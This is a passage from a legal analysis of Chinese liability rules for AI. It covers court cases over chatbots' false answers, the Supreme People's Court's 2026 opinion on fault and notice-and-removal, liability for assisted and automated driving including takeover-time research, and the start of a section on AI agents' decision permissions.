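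The government is building up outside review centres, which can assess projects for organisations that lack a capable committee. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that trials would begin in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones. In August the industry ministry was still organising this work in several cities, according to Beijing News' *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). The same centre cannot conduct both the first and second reviews of a project. But centres are commissioned by the organisations they review, and the 2026 Measures do not regulate their fees or stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one.

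## When a chatbot gives false information: the courts on provider fault

Chinese courts have applied the Civil Code, which governs compensation, to two prominent disputes over false AI answers. A court in Hangzhou dismissed a user's claim over wrong information about a university. Courts in Nanjing held the search company Baidu liable for an answer containing a false claim that a lawyer had a criminal conviction. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026 now guides judges in both kinds of case.

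### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou dispute began on 29 June 2025, when a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university and received inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses (Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an, 2026, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*). When he objected, the app's replies repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the next reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

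Under Chinese law a promise binds only if someone makes a "declaration of intent", an outward expression of a will to create legal obligations. A chatbot cannot make one because it has no legal personality. The user could still argue that the company had made the promise through its software, but the court rejected this for four reasons:

- the AI could not act as the company's messenger, agent or representative;
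- the company had not used the model to form or communicate its own intentions;
- neither common understanding nor business practice gave the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise;
- nothing showed that the company had agreed to be bound by the model's output.

Only the first reason applies to every chatbot. Suppose an airline tells customers that its chatbot can approve refunds, and the chatbot approves one by mistake. The airline chose the chatbot to communicate its decisions and invited customers to rely on it, so the Hangzhou court's reasoning would not clearly excuse the airline from paying the refund.

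### Why the user's claim failed

The user also sought compensation for the false information itself. If the chatbot were a product, the company could be strictly liable for a defect, and he would not have to prove carelessness. The court treated the chatbot as a service and applied Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the general rule of fault liability.

The court reasoned that a chatbot has no single, specific use, that there is no workable standard for inspecting its quality, and that its text is not usually highly dangerous in the Code's sense. It added that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what a model generates, and that strict liability could hold back the industry. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, defended the decision not to apply strict liability in a comment published with Song and Wu's account. Xiao argued that a traditional product has fixed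 functions and risks, while a model generates each answer afresh and may never repeat it exactly.

The point about quality standards has weakened since the user sued, because a national standard for generative AI that covers serious inaccuracy has taken effect. However, the standard relies on a pass rate for a sample, which cannot establish whether a particular answer was defective.

How dangerous false information is depends on its subject. An error about a drug dose could kill, while the wrong campus address may only waste someone's afternoon. *规则转译* (Sun Haoliang, 2026) defends the distinction by arguing that generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly cause bodily harm, while AI built into physical goods such as cars falls under product liability. Under that distinction, a patient who followed a chatbot's false advice on a dose would have to prove fault, even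 though the injury was physical.

The Hangzhou court divided the provider's duty of care into three parts:

- for illegal and harmful content, strict review;
- for the technology's limits, prominent warnings, including an immediate one in situations that involve the user's major interests;
- for accuracy, the technical measures in common use across the industry.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the same article that the first duty concerns results, so a provider is at fault if its model generates content that the law prohibits. The duty of accuracy, which applied to the false campus information, requires only reasonable effort. The court decided that the company had done enough by placing notices about the limits of AI-generated content on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and by adopting retrieval-augmented generation, in which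 a model looks up documents before it answers.

The finding on warnings is open to criticism. The company's notices were general, but the court's own test requires an immediate warning when major interests are at stake. Choosing a university could easily qualify. A general notice is also less useful when the app responds to a sceptical user by repeating the error and offering money. The court could reasonably have asked whether the app warned him again at that point.

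But the claim would probably have failed under strict liability too. The user said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent time and money checking the facts and pursuing the dispute. He produced no evidence of loss, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision about applying. Product liability also requires harm and causation, so the case is a poor test of how much the choice of fault liability matters.

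Neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the judgment to December 2025, while Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, puts the dismissal in January 2026. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* calls the ruling a precedent, though it does not formally bind other Chinese courts.

### The lawyer and the explosion conviction

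Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, regularly searches for his own name. In September 2024 he found that Baidu's search suggestions included questions about how long his prison sentence was and when he had been released, according to Red Star News' *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). He sent a formal letter to Baidu's legal department on 27 September, and also complained by email, through a Baidu hotline and through a Beijing government hotline. He received replies but says the material kept coming back.

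Three days after the letter, he searched for how many years "lawyer Li Xiaoliang" had been sentenced to. The answer from Baidu's "AI smart answer" was three years, for causing an explosion, and it included a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. It linked to what appeared to be a criminal judgment against another man of the same name. A similar search, about how long he had been out of prison, produced the correct answer that he was practising law and had no record of imprisonment.

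Baidu argued that the information came from other websites, that the wording of Li's query had shaped the answer, and that models at the time could not reliably tell apart people with the same name. It also said that it could not have foreseen the harm and that the law should protect a provider of neutral technology. Li replied that he had not thought up the query but had clicked on a phrase that Baidu's search page suggested.

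The Jiangbei New Area court ruled for Li, and by May 2026 the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court had upheld the decision. The photograph showed who the answer was about, and Baidu's AI had combined it with the text. Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) reports the appeal court's reasoning that Baidu was the producer and publisher of the answer, with a heavier duty to review content and control risk, because it had actively assembled, processed and displayed the information. The 2023 generative AI rules likewise make the provider a producer of content. The courts did not find Baidu liable for the search suggestions.

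Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, gives the best answer to Baidu's claim that it could not foresee the harm. In Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), Xu argues that false output is a known risk of language models and that fault depends on whether the company took the precautions available to it. Baidu could have predicted that a system answering questions about named people would sometimes confuse two of them, and that falsely reporting a criminal conviction would do serious damage, even though it could not have predicted an error about Li in particular.

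Other scholars quoted in the article, including Zhang Linghan and Fang Huiying, would require platforms to check claims about crime against an authoritative database or several independent sources. That would catch an invented conviction, but it might not have caught this error. If the linked judgment was genuine, a second source might only have confirmed that someone called Li Xiaoliang was convicted, when Baidu needed to check whether he was the man in the photograph.

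Li had asked for the removal of all the false information, an apology at the top of Baidu's homepage for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for emotional distress. The court ordered only a written apology. It took into account that the technology was at an early stage and that Baidu had since taken remedial steps.

Baidu missed the ten-day deadline, and Li had to apply for enforcement. By 22 September 2026 Baidu had apologised to him, describing such errors as hard to avoid anywhere in the world at that stage of the technology. Its application for a retrial was still pending.

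Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, praises the court for leaving AI companies room to make mistakes and improve. But this leniency weakens deterrence. Li spent about two years obtaining a letter, and a company that faces nothing worse has little financial reason to invest in preventing another false claim that someone was convicted.

When a Red Star News reporter asked Baidu's chatbot about Li in September 2026, it returned no relevant information, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Li suspects that Baidu has blocked his name, and he is considering another lawsuit. A block would prevent the chatbot from repeating the accusation, but it would also hide accurate information about Li, who needs clients to find him, and about everyone else with his name.

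| Issue | Hangzhou | Nanjing |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | The user who asked the question | The person described in the answer |
| Interest at stake | Money and a chance to apply | Reputation |
| Provider's care | Sufficient: warnings and industry techniques | Insufficient: false text joined to a real photograph |
| Harm | No evidence of loss | A lower public reputation |
| Result | Claim dismissed | Written apology, no compensation |

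The two outcomes can be reconciled because a warning can prompt a user to check an answer before relying on it, but gives much less protection to a person the answer defames. Li could not control whether a prospective client would read Baidu's notices or look up the judgment.

### People who publish a chatbot's answer

Someone who copies a chatbot's false answer into a post or video can be liable too. *AI生成不是免责事由！* (Beijing Internet Court, 2026) describes a case in which a man asked an AI tool for a video script about a livestreamer who had died. The tool searched several articles and added that the streamer's team had pressed him to keep working although his doctor had told him to rest. The man recorded the script without checking it. His screen recording proved that AI had written the text, but the court held that he had a duty to verify it. He had to apologise to the streamer's agency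 and pay part of its losses.

Workers' Daily reports a similar case in Hangzhou's Binjiang district, where a blogger published an AI-written article that presented an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company. The court ordered him to pay 30,000 yuan, whereas Baidu paid no damages for showing a false conviction. The injuries were different, so the difference in damages does not prove that courts treat bloggers more harshly. But fault is easier to establish in the blogger's case because he could have checked the article before publishing it.

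### Fault liability as the national default

Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion applies fault liability to harm involving AI unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. As Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the claimant in an ordinary fault case must generally prove that the defendant was careless. Where a statute presumes fault, the defendant must prove that it was not careless.

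The exception could matter to someone in Li's position. The Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault when an organisation's handling of personal information infringes a person's rights in it. A victim whose name and photograph appear in a false answer might therefore sue under that law as well as for defamation. On the personal information claim, the provider would have to prove that it took care.

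To judge fault, courts should weigh together:

- the setting in which the AI is used, its degree of autonomy, the transparency of the technology and the size and reach of the risk;
- the steps that developers, providers and others took to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- the user's ability to foresee and control the harm that might follow from using AI to infringe someone's rights.

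The more the user could foresee and control the harm, the stronger the case for making the user pay. Someone who asks an AI system to make a fake video of a neighbour taking a bribe knows what harm it may do and can decide not to share it, whereas someone who asks where a campus is cannot foresee that the answer will be false.

The opinion does not rank these factors. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, supports the document overall but finds its standard for judging fault, and the limits of exemption for open and closed models, still hard to apply. As a starting point, Article 2 tells courts to consider how general and specialised models, and open and closed ones, differ in how they work, how their risks spread and how much control anyone has over them. For example, a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can change it when someone complains, but a developer that has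 published its model for download cannot correct the copies on other people's computers.

Developers who supply open-source code modules for free receive extra protection. Courts may find them not liable if they disclose the modules' functions and safety risks, according to Cheng Zijiao (2026) in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. A start-up that builds a chatbot from such modules could then be the only defendant able to pay damages.

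Supporters of the fault rule stress its benefits to industry. In a state television interview that China Daily published as *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said the rule would prevent indiscriminate liability from discouraging innovation. However, members of the court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, said judges should curb the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to Jiang Peishan's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

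### Whether greater autonomy raises the duty of care

Article 3 directs judges to consider a system's autonomy but does not specify whether it counts for or against the provider. The court's drafters have published a commentary on the opinion. In an account of the drafting, Jiang reports that the commentary deals with infringements too obvious to ignore, but mentions no position on autonomy in it.

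One argument is that autonomy should reduce the provider's liability, because fault depends on what a person could foresee and prevent, and a more autonomous system is harder for its provider to predict. The Hangzhou court used this reasoning when it cited providers' limited control as a ground for rejecting strict liability. *最高法发布重要《意见》* (Meng Yaxu, 2026) reports that Judge Li Jian said at the opinion's launch that liability in copyright cases should match control and the duty of care. A provider could cite that principle in its favour too.

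Greater autonomy is a stronger argument for holding the provider liable than for excusing it. The provider chooses how much autonomy to give a system and whether to release it. Greater autonomy also leaves users fewer chances to catch a mistake. If a chatbot drafts a false accusation, its user can delete it, but if the software also emails the accusation to someone's employer, nobody may see the error in time. Reducing liability as autonomy increases would reward providers for removing users' chances to review what the system does.

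Both arguments can be right, because they concern different moments. A provider may be unable to predict a particular output but still able to test the system beforehand, limit what it can do on its own and build in a way to stop it. Article 3's references to preventive steps and technical possibility would allow a court to demand more of this preparation for a more autonomous system. However, a judge could use the same factors to demand less, and the opinion does not rule that out.

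### Notice and removal

Article 7 adapts a rule that Chinese law already applies to online platforms. If generative AI produces content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, the injured person can notify the provider. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the person's real identity. A provider that does not promptly take necessary measures, such as no longer generating that content, is liable for the harm caused. The article does not define "promptly" in hours or days.

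Cheng reports that Zhou Jiahai, director of the court's research office, explained the rule by saying that a provider cannot predict, review and intercept every answer, because output depends on training data, the model's parameters and what users type. The provider can act once someone has pointed out a particular infringement. According to Jiang, the drafters also thought generative AI was similar enough to earlier online services to justify borrowing the platform rule.

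The comparison with platforms is limited because a model can generate the same accusation again in other words, while a platform can delete a post once. To prevent this, a provider may have to block a name, filter the output or retrain the model, and each method can fail or remove too much. Li's experience shows both problems.

Victims also have to discover the falsehood. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot about an applicant, and it replies that her last employer dismissed her for theft. The recruiter rejects her and never mentions the answer. Unlike most defamatory posts, the conversation is private, so she cannot find the false claim and report it. If she learns of it months later and sends a notice, the provider must stop repeating it, but Article 7 does not expressly require the provider to compensate her for the lost job.

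For that, she would have to rely on the general fault rule. Article 7 makes a provider liable if it ignores a notice, but does not exempt every provider that received no notice. The Nanjing courts held Baidu at fault for how its system put the answer together, and Xu argues that a company with this active role cannot use the platform rule at all. But Article 7 also requires judges to determine providers' liability "prudently", and a cautious court may start to treat notice as a precondition for liability. If Baidu obtains its retrial, the case could clarify whether notice is required, though Li had already complained before he recorded the false answer.

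Under a separate rule in Article 7, a user who deliberately induces a model to generate infringing content is liable for the resulting harm. If the provider fails to stop the output or block the relevant prompts after the victim notifies it, the victim can also claim against the provider, which shares liability with the user under Article 1195 of the Civil Code for the additional harm its delay caused. The provider therefore has a strong reason to act quickly once notified, but may owe nothing for harm that occurred before the notice.

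An injunction may be faster than a lawsuit for damages. Under Article 8, victims can seek one if they have evidence that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. Liu Yan (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that Si Yanli, deputy director of the court's research office, gave the example of someone whose face appears in fabricated sexual material. A judge can order the user to stop and tell the AI provider to take necessary measures. An injunction limits further harm but does not compensate victims for harm already done.

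### Infringement too obvious to ignore

Under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, an online service provider is jointly liable with a user if it knows or should know that the user is infringing someone's rights through its service and does not take the necessary measures. This can apply even if no one has complained. Lawyers call this the "red flag" rule because the infringement is as visible as a red flag.

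The opinion has no article on this, but the adjudication committee told the drafters that courts might apply Article 1197 to AI companies that overlook obvious infringement. Jiang quotes the committee as saying that companies "cannot just profit without bearing responsibility". For example, if an image app promotes a template for undressing people in photographs, and its staff can see that thousands of users are uploading pictures of the same actress, the company should not be able to defend itself by saying that she has not complained to it.

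Article 1197 fits malicious users better than spontaneous model errors, because it presupposes that a user has infringed someone's rights. A person who asks an innocent question and receives a defamatory answer has done nothing wrong. If a provider knows that its model's answers regularly include false criminal convictions and does nothing, its own fault under Article 1165 is a more natural basis for liability. The practical result may be the same, but the victim would have to persuade a judge that the platform rules are only part of the provider's duty.

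### What a victim has to prove

A person defamed by a chatbot must usually prove that the system generated the statement, that the statement was false and identified them, that it damaged their reputation, and that the provider was at fault. To get compensation, they also need evidence of loss. A dated screenshot, a complaint and proof that the provider received the complaint can establish much of this. A user misled about a fact, as in the Hangzhou case, may find it harder to prove loss and causation than to prove that the answer was wrong.

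When the provider had no notice, fault is the hardest element to prove, because most of the evidence about its tests, known errors and available safeguards is inside the company. The court explicitly eased this problem for copyright owners. Once they show that the AI generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to their work, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence on its training data, the training process and how the model operates. Article 7 contains no equivalent for defamation or privacy, although a person whom a chatbot falsely describes as convicted of a crime is no better able to inspect the model than a copyright owner is.

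Such a victim must rely on the opinion's general rules of evidence. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents or electronic data it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the material is unfavourable to the party withholding it. Judges must also guide the parties on what evidence they need, and can draw on expert witnesses and technical investigators.

These rules help only if the evidence still exists. Providers must keep network logs for at least six months, so a victim who discovers the statement a year later may find that the provider has already deleted them.

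### A filing number in court

Completing a generative AI filing does not make a provider immune from civil claims. Article 3 does not mention filing among the factors for judging fault. Those factors concern what the provider did to prevent harm, which a filing number alone does not show.

Passing the pre-release assessment does not show that a provider took reasonable care over any particular risk, because a provider can pass despite some failures. A missing filing would not by itself win a victim's case either. The regulator may act on it, but the victim must still show that the provider's carelessness caused the harm.

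The work behind a filing is more useful to a defendant than the filing number. Test results, records of blocked answers and a working complaints channel can help show reasonable care. Zhao expects a company's safeguards, technical records and response to complaints to affect how courts decide liability.

The same documents can also help the victim. If a company's pre-launch tests had shown its model confusing people with the same name, the results would prove that the company knew of the danger. The regulator does not publish these assessments, so a victim would probably need the court to order the company to hand them over.

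## Automated driving: how liability is split between driver and manufacturer

Cars are the clearest exception to the fault rule that protects chatbot providers, because a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defective car injures someone. Chinese driving law also comes closest to tying responsibility to the degree of automation, because the duties of the person in the driver's seat depend on which driving tasks the car is performing.

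### Assistance and conditional automation

China's recommended standard GB/T 40429-2021 grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. According to *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* (沈, 2024), the standard's drafters modelled it on the American standard SAE J3016. Most disputes about liability concern the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes this requirement in its definition of a combined assistance system. Liu Xi's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026), a report in National Business Daily, explains that such a system helps a driver who continuously observes the traffic and controls the vehicle.

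At level 3, called conditional automation, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The person may look away but must take over when the system signals them to. A level 4 system does not rely on anyone to take over.

Suppose a lorry drops a crate into the lane ahead while the driver of the car behind is reading a message. At level 2, the driver should have seen the crate. At level 3, the driver may have been allowed to read the message, and the system has to detect the crate and either avoid it or ask the driver to take over in time. The same car can offer level 2 on some roads and level 3 on others, so a court has to establish which was active when the crate fell.

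Advertising has made this distinction less clear. Zhang Ning, a vice-president of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, told the newspaper that nothing below level 3 should be called automated driving. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026, buyers can claim against a manufacturer or seller that misleads them about a car's level of automation. Such a claim may compensate the buyer, but it does not excuse a driver who believed the advertisement and stopped watching the road.

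### What makes an AI product defective

The opinion treats AI products separately from generative AI services. According to the Supreme People's Court's announcement, the opinion covers the definition of an AI product and the test for a defect, among other matters. Article 46 of the Product Quality Law sets the basic statutory test, and Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, summarises that test as an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property. A product is also defective if it fails to meet a national or industry standard that protects health and safety.

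Huang complained in 2020 that AI products had no system of safety standards. Mandatory standards for cars are beginning to fill that gap. A victim can prove a defect directly by showing that a driver-assistance system failed to meet one of these standards. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, found no workable quality standard for a chatbot. The case is harder when a car passes every required test and then mistakes a white trailer for the sky. Article 46 leaves room to argue about whether meeting the standards is a complete defense to a defect claim.

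A car is plainly a product, and its driving software is part of it. It is less clear whether software sold alone is a product. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on reforming product liability, argues that physical form should not be the test and that even the information an AI system generates could be a product. It proposes that courts distinguish products from services by type. That approach could extend strict liability to some chatbot answers, which the Hangzhou court refused to do.

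The same article proposes that courts consider a product's instructions, its updates and anything it learns after sale when they look for a defect. Updates are a problem because the Product Quality Law excuses a producer if the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation. Suppose a manufacturer sells a car in January and sends it new software in March that makes it brake late for cyclists. Read literally, the defence might excuse the manufacturer even though its update created the danger. The article proposes adapting the defence to updates and learning, which seems right when the producer still controls the software. Huang similarly concludes that a producer that can reach a sold product through its servers should have to disable or repair it remotely when it becomes dangerous.

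### Who pays the victim first

China has no special compensation rule for automated cars, so courts apply the ordinary law on traffic accidents and defective products. *读懂最高法新规* (第一财经, 2026) summarises a commentary in which the opinion's drafters explain the order of steps. The court first decides how far each party to the accident is responsible, for example the car's side and a pedestrian. It then uses the cause of the crash to decide who within each side finally bears the loss. If a defect caused the crash, the victim can claim from the manufacturer or the seller.

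Under the Civil Code, insurance normally pays first. The car's compulsory policy pays up to its limit, any commercial policy pays next, and the people or companies at fault owe what remains. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove a software defect before receiving any compensation.

For assisted driving, the opinion adds that a victim can sue the driver together with the manufacturer or seller when a vehicle defect and the driver's fault combine to cause the same harm. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, the court divides the loss according to each party's responsibility, or equally if it cannot determine the shares. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University calls this sharing between "human and machine" in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). The phrase is imprecise because the party that pays alongside the driver is a company.

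### One crash, 1 million yuan

In this example, a car hits a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully, and the loss is 1 million yuan. To keep the arithmetic simple, the driver also owns the car and insurance is left out. The 60:40 split below is only an illustration, because neither the opinion nor Article 1172 sets percentages.

| What the court finds | Driver or user bears | Manufacturer bears |
|---|---|---|
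| Assistance on, driver looking at a phone, no defect | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Assistance on, driver looking at a phone, defective camera; court splits 60:40 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Same facts, but the court cannot determine the shares | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Automation on, no request to take over, defective camera | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Automation on, no request to take over, no defect proved | Probably 1,000,000, as the car's side | 0 |

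The second row shows a limit of the sharing rule in Article 1172, under which each party owes only its own share. The drafters say that suing the manufacturer as well matters most when the driver cannot pay and the insurance is too small. But if the driver has just 100,000 yuan, the pedestrian collects that and the manufacturer's 400,000, and half the loss goes unpaid. The opinion refers to Article 1172 "and other provisions", so a court could make both parties liable for the whole sum where another article allows it, for instance because each party's wrongful act alone was enough to cause all the harm.

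The last row is the most troubling because the Road Traffic Safety Law makes the car's side compensate a pedestrian who was not at fault, even if the driver did nothing wrong. A driver who was entitled to look away could therefore owe the full loss if nobody could prove a defect. Insurance would reduce what the driver pays, but it would spread the cost among car owners while the company that wrote the driving software paid nothing.

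The opinion has no rule for sharing liability when the car is driving itself. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told 第一财经 that an automated car has no driver whose driving could be at fault. He does not rule out a duty to supervise the vehicle, but would let future practice define it. His explanation fits level 4 better than level 3, where someone must still take over when the system requests it. If that person ignores a timely request and a defect also contributes to the harm, the opinion does not prevent a court from applying Article 1172 directly, because the article covers separate wrongs of any kind that cause the same harm.

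### The second before impact

In some crashes, the assistance system switches itself off about a second before the collision and prompts the driver to take over. The opinion has no rule on late disengagement, and a driver using assistance is responsible throughout, whether or not the system is still on at impact. Liu Xi's headline, that manufacturers can no longer use such disengagements to shed blame, overstates the opinion. The opinion does give victims the chance to argue that the system was defective and to see the data.

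To establish the cause of a crash, a court may require the manufacturer, seller or operator to supply true and complete event records, as far as the case needs them. This discretionary power goes further than the general rules of evidence, which are all that someone defamed by a chatbot can rely on. Ji Xuehong, who heads a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, argues in Liu Xi's report that the better-informed party should also carry more of the burden of proof, which the opinion does not require. Under Ji's approach, a manufacturer could use the records to show that a driver ignored a warning, but would bear the risk if the records were missing.

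A mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, also requires automated cars to have data recording systems, and applied to new models from January 2026. A useful record has to go back well before the impact. If it showed only that a person was in control at the moment of collision, the driver would appear responsible even when the system had handed over control too late for anyone to avoid the crash.

### Drivers who defeat the monitoring system

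Cars with driver assistance check that the driver is paying attention, often by sensing hands on the steering wheel. Some drivers fool the sensors with accessories sold as "smart-driving magic devices" so they can sleep or use a phone. Under the opinion, a driver who turns on driver assistance, uses such a device to evade monitoring and causes an accident faces prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime.

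The Supreme People's Court had already published a case of this kind, guiding case 271. In September 2025 a man identified as Wang Mouqun got into his car drunk, turned on driver assistance with a device fitted, and went to sleep in the front passenger seat. The car travelled for 20 minutes before it stopped. The court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days of detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes the case as setting a unified standard for courts nationwide, under which a driver remains liable even after leaving the driver's seat.

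Wang's offence was drunk driving, which the prosecution could prove without showing that there had been an accident. What the opinion says about devices applies only if there has been one. Neither covers a sober driver who uses a device to fool the sensor, sleeps, and arrives safely, though the police may still be able to punish the driver for an ordinary traffic violation.

Scholars disagree about criminal liability once a car drives itself. Pi Yong, in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, argues that a person who fails to take over, or takes over too late to change the outcome, commits no traffic crime under current law. He would place the main criminal responsibility on the manufacturer, including for safety after sale. Wei Chao (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, also protects the user, arguing that people are entitled to trust the system to obey traffic law. He adds that a manufacturer that breaches its duty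 of care cannot escape liability because its algorithm is opaque. Neither argument helps someone in Wang's position, because the user of an assistance system has no right to stop driving.

### Permits for conditional automation

A manufacturer cannot enable level 3 for its customers on its own. In November 2023 four ministries opened a pilot programme for level 3 and level 4 cars that were ready for mass production. Each car needs product approval and may then run only in a limited area. Han Kun's *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (2023) explains that the manufacturer must apply jointly with an organisation that will operate the cars. That organisation monitors the vehicles in real time, manages the safety operators, who must sit in the driver's seat, and takes on duties concerning accident liability.

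Under the programme's official guide, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, officials examine the manufacturer's organisation, which will go on changing the product, as well as the product itself. The manufacturer needs a dedicated development body and full-time teams for functional safety, cybersecurity, data security and software updates. It must also understand the system well enough to define the boundaries between the perception, decision and control components.

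The ministries chose nine consortia in June 2024. On 15 December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two level 3 models. A Changan saloon could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on listed roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox saloon at up to 80 km/h on listed roads in Beijing. Companies in the consortia were to operate the cars, so the permits did not make level 3 driving available to private owners. In September 2026, Zhang Li said there were still almost no automated cars on Chinese roads outside tests and demonstrations. Robotaxis are an exception, and Wei reports large driverless services in Wuhan, Chongqing, Beijing and Shenzhen.

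China is preparing rules for a wider release of automated cars. It published its first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems in the first week of August 2026, according to 第一财经. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which lawmakers took up later that month, would make the manufacturer or importer answer to the authorities if a car breaks traffic law while its automated function is active. If the function is off, or the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules for drivers would apply. Manufacturers would also have to tell users truthfully under what conditions the system can drive.

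This rule would be the most direct link between automation and responsibility in any of the Chinese rules on AI, but it covers only violations and their penalties. A manufacturer that pays the fine for running a red light does not automatically owe compensation to the cyclist it hit, though the violation would be useful evidence of a defect. The rule would also make late disengagement more important. If the system drives towards a red light and hands control to the driver one second before the line, the manufacturer will argue that automation was no longer active. Lawmakers could prevent this argument by counting a short period after each handover as automated driving.

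### Whether a person can take over in time

Conditional automation works only if a driver who has stopped paying attention can take over again at short notice. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulators, by letting people read or use a phone while the car drives and then sounding an alarm.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a reassuringly short mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 80 km/h, the maximum speed under the Arcfox permit, a car covers about 60 metres in that time. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had practised, and more slowly when they were holding a device.

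The spread of takeover times matters more for safety than the mean. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from a car travelling at about 113 km/h when nothing dangerous was happening. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds for those who were reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 80 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled about 570 metres before taking control. The drivers were under no pressure, so a real emergency would probably have shortened the longest times.

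The time a driver takes to touch the wheel also understates how hard it is to take over. In *“Take Over!”*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but handled the situation worse. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. The event record can therefore show that a driver was in control while they were still driving badly because of the handover.

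The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does not bind China, but it offers a benchmark. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must generally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts bringing the car to a safe stop. Ten seconds is more than enough for the average driver in these studies, but not for the slowest, so the regulation makes the car stop itself. This is a better safeguard than a longer countdown, which would not help a driver who has fainted. A sudden hazard such as the fallen crate may leave only two or three seconds, so the system has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

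These results support a driver's duty that begins before the alarm sounds. Guo Xuanchen (2025), in *自动驾驶汽车法律规制中“驾驶人”概念的重塑*, proposes that Chinese law keep the concept of a driver but divide it into a human driver and a corporate driver, the supplier of the automated system. The human driver would have to stay fit to take over and do so when asked, while the supplier would have to keep the system working properly. A person could read while the car drives itself at level 3, but could not drink alcohol or climb into the back seat. A court could then blame someone for making takeover impossible, which is easier to prove and fairer than blaming them for needing eight seconds to take over when the average driver needs three.

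Guo's scheme still needs a limit on what the supplier may demand of the human. Most of the experiments used alert volunteers who knew they were in a study, and a commuter on the two-hundredth uneventful trip will probably be slower to respond. If a manufacturer knows from its fleet data that one driver in twenty misses the deadline, a system that depends on every driver meeting it is arguably defective, even if the drivers who miss it are also at fault.

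## AI agents: user permission, confirmation and the provider's duties

Chinese policy on AI agents starts by dividing decisions between the user and the software, much as the law on assisted driving depends on which tasks belong to the driver and which to the car. The main document is the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, which the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued on 8 May 2026. Point numbers below follow the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

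The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". A phone assistant that opens an airline's app and buys a ticket has all of these capabilities, whereas a chatbot that only recommends a flight lacks execution. The definition sets no minimum degree of autonomy, so it can also cover industrial systems such as the agents at the telecoms company ZTE's plant in Nanjing, which decide overnight which stock to move closer to the production line. Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026), which describes the plant, cites survey data showing that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026.

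### Which decisions belong to the user

Point 6 of the Opinions divides decisions into three groups: those reserved for the user, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. It calls for clear boundaries between the groups but does not assign any decisions to them. It therefore does not settle the questions Geopolitechs raises about whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or email customers without asking the user.

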